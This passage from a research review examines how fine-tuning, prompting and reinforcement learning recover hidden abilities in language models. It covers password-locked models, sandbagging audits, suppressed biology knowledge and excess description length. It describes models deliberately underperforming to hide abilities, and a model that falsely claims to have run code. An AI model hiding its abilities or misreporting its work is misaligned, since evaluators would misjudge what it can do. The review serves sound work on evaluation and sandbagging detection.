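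They did this for four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the answers were long, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One program can't teach a model to solve hundreds of unrelated programming problems, so the ability must have already been in the weights. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, probably because the right choice among four options supplies at most two bits on average, while a complete program shows in detail what a good answer looks like.

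The examples also had to be good. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they did with the password. Adding more examples did not help. An evaluator who has only mediocre examples may therefore underestimate a model. This is most likely when the model is better at the task than the people who write the examples.

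Training on one task could unlock another. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, training it on good answers to one kind of problem usually restored its performance on the other. This worked even when each task had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Within mathematics, training on one difficulty level unlocked the others completely, while on MMLU the results varied by subject. Training on subjects that the researchers had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the rest.

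### Unlocking with rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock models without any good examples, using only a score for each attempt. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers before the next round. Fifty rounds, or 32,000 attempts, recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes.

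Reinforcement learning was less reliable in mathematics. The locked model, imitating Pythia-1B, rarely solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. When a model produced random tokens unless it saw the password, reinforcement learning had no good answers to build on. Fine-tuning first on mediocre examples often led to high scores in fewer steps.

The ability was in the weights throughout these experiments, so a model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

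### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In 2025 another group of researchers hid models' abilities with a method that makes them harder to recover, then compared several ways of bringing them out. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and on a set of programming problems. The ways they compared included prompting, such as showing the model solved examples or writing the opening of its answer, and steering, which changes the model's internal states while it runs.

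On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both ordinary locked models and more resistant ones. Combining several methods helped, but steering did not work. On the programming problems, only further training unlocked the resistant models. The researchers could either fine-tune on correct solutions or train the model not to refuse requests, and they recommend the second method when no good solutions are available. Someone using only prompts would have badly underestimated these models' programming ability.

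### Whether planted gaps resemble natural ones

A planted gap is probably easier to close than a natural one. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, answering well if the password is present and badly if it is not, while a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do each task well, so the hidden answers may have been easier to bring out than something a model learned only incidentally. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform on purpose, whether because of goals that emerged in training or reasoning during the test.

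How a model acquires the lock also affects how much data it takes to unlock it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks, with 18 million weights, to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits. Some networks learned the full task first and the lock afterwards. Others learned both together from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small number of examples.

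In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested some natural gaps, though these concerned what models tend to do rather than what they can do. They expected a model to learn a behaviour more easily if it already behaved that way in some situations. To test this, they fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change.

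The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but it had taken an extensive search to find prompts that make it do so. Fine-tuning 5 per cent of the trainable weights raised this behaviour to 64 per cent of the level it reached when all of them were fine-tuned. The same search had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, and for these behaviours the figure was zero. The difference between the two kinds of behaviour disappeared when fine-tuning could change all the trainable weights.

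Tendencies that the researchers had planted showed a similar pattern, which is some evidence that planted gaps are realistic. But difficulty learning a behavior did not always mean that the ability was missing. Gemma 3 27B, which is prone to sounding distressed in long conversations, needed fewer trainable weights to learn to sound distressed in single replies than to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can presumably write Greek already, but it doesn't tend to do so when someone asks a question in English.

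### Relearning suppressed and missing knowledge

Comparing a model with models that never learned the subject is a better test of ability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried several ways of keeping biology out of them. They then fine-tuned each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did. The table shows how much text this took.

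| How the researchers removed biology | Fine-tuning text, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Suppressed it after ordinary training | 13 |
| Left out biology articles | 85 |
| Left out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 |
| Confined it to certain weights during training, then deleted them | 92 |

Suppressed knowledge came back with about a seventh of the text that the other models needed. This ratio varies a good deal between experiments, so it doesn't draw a clear line between hidden and missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used the same suppression method on models with 1.8 billion weights. Models trained without the unwanted documents needed 1.5 times as much text as the suppressed model, while models trained without the individual unwanted tokens needed 13 times as much. Documents that pass a filter can still contain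 scattered facts about a subject, which may explain part of the difference.

Training can also make a subject harder for a model to learn than if it had never seen the subject. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during the original training, in addition to leaving out documents about it, more than doubled the amount of text needed to learn it later. A model that learns something slowly may therefore lack the knowledge, or earlier training may have made it resistant to learning it.

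### Excess description length

The experiments so far measure how much training a model needs to reach a certain score. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information the model takes in during that training. Their measure uses the model's loss on each training example, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A loss of 2.0 nats means a probability of about 14 per cent, and 0.5 nats means about 61 per cent.

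Let ℓ_i be the loss on training example i just before the model updates on it, and let L_test be the average loss of the finished model on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = Σ_{i=1}^{n} (ℓ_i − L_test).

The name comes from a way of sending data. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and one sends the other the correct answers. With a suitable code, each answer takes as many nats to send as the model's current loss on it, so answers the model already expects take few. After each answer, both people update their copies in the same way. The excess description length is the total number of nats used to send the answers, minus the number needed to send as many new answers using the finished model. It estimates how much information the model has absorbed that also helps with new examples.

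Suppose a model's losses on five training examples are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 nats, and its final test loss is 0.5. Its excess is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2 nats, or about 3 bits. If another model's loss stays at 2.0 for 200 examples before falling to 0.5, its excess is 200 × 1.5 = 300 nats, or about 433 bits. Both models start and finish with the same losses, so testing them only before and after training would not distinguish them.

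The first model behaves as if it already had the ability and needed only a hint about what to do, while the second behaves as if it had to learn the content of the task. The difference also shows as the training set grows. The table gives the excess in nats, assuming that the test loss at each point equals the loss on the next training example.

| Training examples | First model, total | First model, per example | Second model, total | Second model, per example |
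|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 300 | 0.3 |

Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily when training reveals an ability, and to rise at first when training teaches one. They also expect the total excess to be small compared with the improvement when training reveals an ability, and large when it teaches one.

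Experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, described only briefly, support this. The most convincing one varied whether the model already had the ability. After a model was taught a skill such as multiplication in one notation, the information needed for a later task that relied on that skill fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, so fine-tuning on the later task looked like revealing an ability rather than teaching one.

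### What the toy models establish

Most of the paper's argument is based on simplified models of learning. If the correct answers are random, nothing the model learns in training helps with new examples, so the excess is zero on average and memorising the training set is not mistaken for learning. If a rule applies to only 1 per cent of inputs, learning it adds little to the excess, because the measure averages over all inputs.

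Another toy model shows why the excess per example might rise during teaching. Suppose a task involves 100 concepts, a model needs at least one example of each, and every example illustrates one concept chosen at random. It takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. As the model nears full coverage, its predictions on new examples improve, so the excess grows faster. After that, further examples add little.

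Learning an answer format can obscure this pattern. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" but take much longer to learn which answer to give. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer.

Donoway and colleagues also use a toy model to explain how one example can reveal so much. In it, 1,024 rules are equally likely to be the right one, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. If the correct answer is "yes", it identifies the rule and removes ten bits of uncertainty. But that would happen only once in 1,024 cases, and a yes-or-no answer cannot supply more than one bit on average. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write that the average can be much higher, though this does not affect the definition of their measure. An example several hundred tokens long can contain many bits, so it is not surprising that the locked models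 needed only one example.

These models show that the measure behaves sensibly if their assumptions about learning hold. But a large excess need not mean a new ability, because the excess also depends on the training method. Suppose the first model trained so slowly that it needed 100 examples to make the progress it had made with one. Its loss would be about 2.0 for the first 100 examples, 1.0 for the next 100 and 0.5 after that, which gives an excess of 200 nats instead of 2, even though the model and its abilities would be the same. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this and advise keeping the training method fixed in any comparison.

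The measure also applies only to training on correct answers, not to reinforcement learning. For poems, the loss would show only how well the model predicts certain existing poems, not how well it writes.

### Training a handful of weights

Another approach is to limit how much information training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by the same four researchers and several others, measures how much of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models can be closed by training only a few weights. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. That is far too little to store a benchmark's answers, so most of what produced the gain must have been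 in the model already.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, that adjust weights throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83 per cent, and fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain a lot of detail unrelated to correctness, all of which the model has to store.

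The number of trained parameters needed therefore depends on both the training method and what the model already knows. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for similar performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

Much of the 15-point gain may have little to do with mathematics. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same Qwen model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K without further training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained numbers. The baselines probably differ because of the prompt or how the answers were marked. There is better evidence from six benchmarks of harder problems, where 13 trained numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style, for example by making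 answers longer. They tested only mathematics and say the result may not extend to creative writing.

A short update can still be very hard to find. There are about 4 × 10^62 ways to fill 26 bytes, and finding a good one took a full training run. The gibberish prompt that made Llama 2 produce Jalen Brunson's remark was also short and hard to find, but it produced only that remark. The 13 numbers, by contrast, raise scores on problems outside the training set, which makes them much better evidence of an existing ability.

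### Behaviours within reach of a budget

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They propose that post-training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set.

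| Where the behaviour lies | What the original model does | What post-training needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces it in ordinary use | Make it more consistent |
| Tail | Produces it only among many samples | Find the rare successes and make them common |
| Behind a barrier | Needs several unlikely steps in a row | Use search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Unsupported | Cannot reach it | Supply new information or change how the model learns |

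Fine-tuning can seem to create an ability when it only makes rare successes common, as the formula for preference training given earlier shows. Suppose correct answers have a probability of one in 1,000 and a reward of 1, and wrong answers have a reward of 0. With a penalty of β = 0.2 for moving away from the original model, training raises the probability of a correct answer to about 13 per cent, and with β = 0.1 to about 96 per cent. The score rises sharply even though the original model could already produce every one of these correct answers. Li and Liu therefore argue that a higher score alone does not show that training created an ability. Researchers also have to sample the original model many times, as they do in the pass@k dispute.

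Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it can depend on how the original model's outputs are searched. Suppose a solution needs six steps, and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. Plain sampling then takes a million attempts on average to produce a complete solution. If a checker can confirm each step before the model continues, it takes about ten attempts per step, or 60 in all. A budget of 1,000 attempts is therefore far too small for plain sampling but more than enough with the checker. If fine-tuning then makes the solution common, it counts as teaching the ability if only plain sampling is allowed, but as revealing it if the checker is allowed too.

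Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the original model, the sampling method, the way of judging success and the computing budget. This makes their proposal close to the idea of a latent output, and it means that the fourth situation needs a practical definition. They describe its limit as a probability of zero, but softmax never gives exactly zero, so a behaviour can be unsupported only in the sense that it can't be found within the computing budget. Their paper has no experiments and leaves the choice of budget open.

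### Whether there is a sharp line

The clearest cases differ greatly in how much fine-tuning data they needed. A single example revealed hidden programming skill, while models that had never been trained on biology needed tens of millions of tokens to catch up. In other cases, it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it.

Many cases fall in between, however. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the distance between a model and a task as

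C = the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights.

The program can include a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so these methods can all be compared by program length. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers report the shortest ones they found. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions on models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On some tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

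Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching the best scores from a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. On this measure, post-training greatly reduced the information that someone would still have to supply, but it neither simply switched on an ability that was ready for use nor built one from nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length at which a program stops being a small adjustment, and chose not to set one.

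Natural abilities probably vary in the same gradual way, because a model can have learned only part of what a task requires. It may have learned the rules of a verse form but not how to keep to them while telling a story, or an author's favourite subjects but not the rhythm of the author's sentences. Fine-tuning would then reveal some of the skill and teach the rest. Excess description length could help show how much information fine-tuning added, but a single total would not separate what was revealed from what was taught.

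The amount of training a model needs before it shows an ability is most informative when compared with the amount needed by similar models known to have or lack that ability. Researchers could fine-tune three versions of a model that start with the same low score: one with the ability hidden behind a password, one that never saw the relevant material, and an ordinary one. If they use the same examples and training method for all three, the ordinary model's learning curve might resemble one of the others or fall between them. The resistant models in *DETER* show that even this comparison could mislead, so the researchers would also need to know how the ordinary model was trained.
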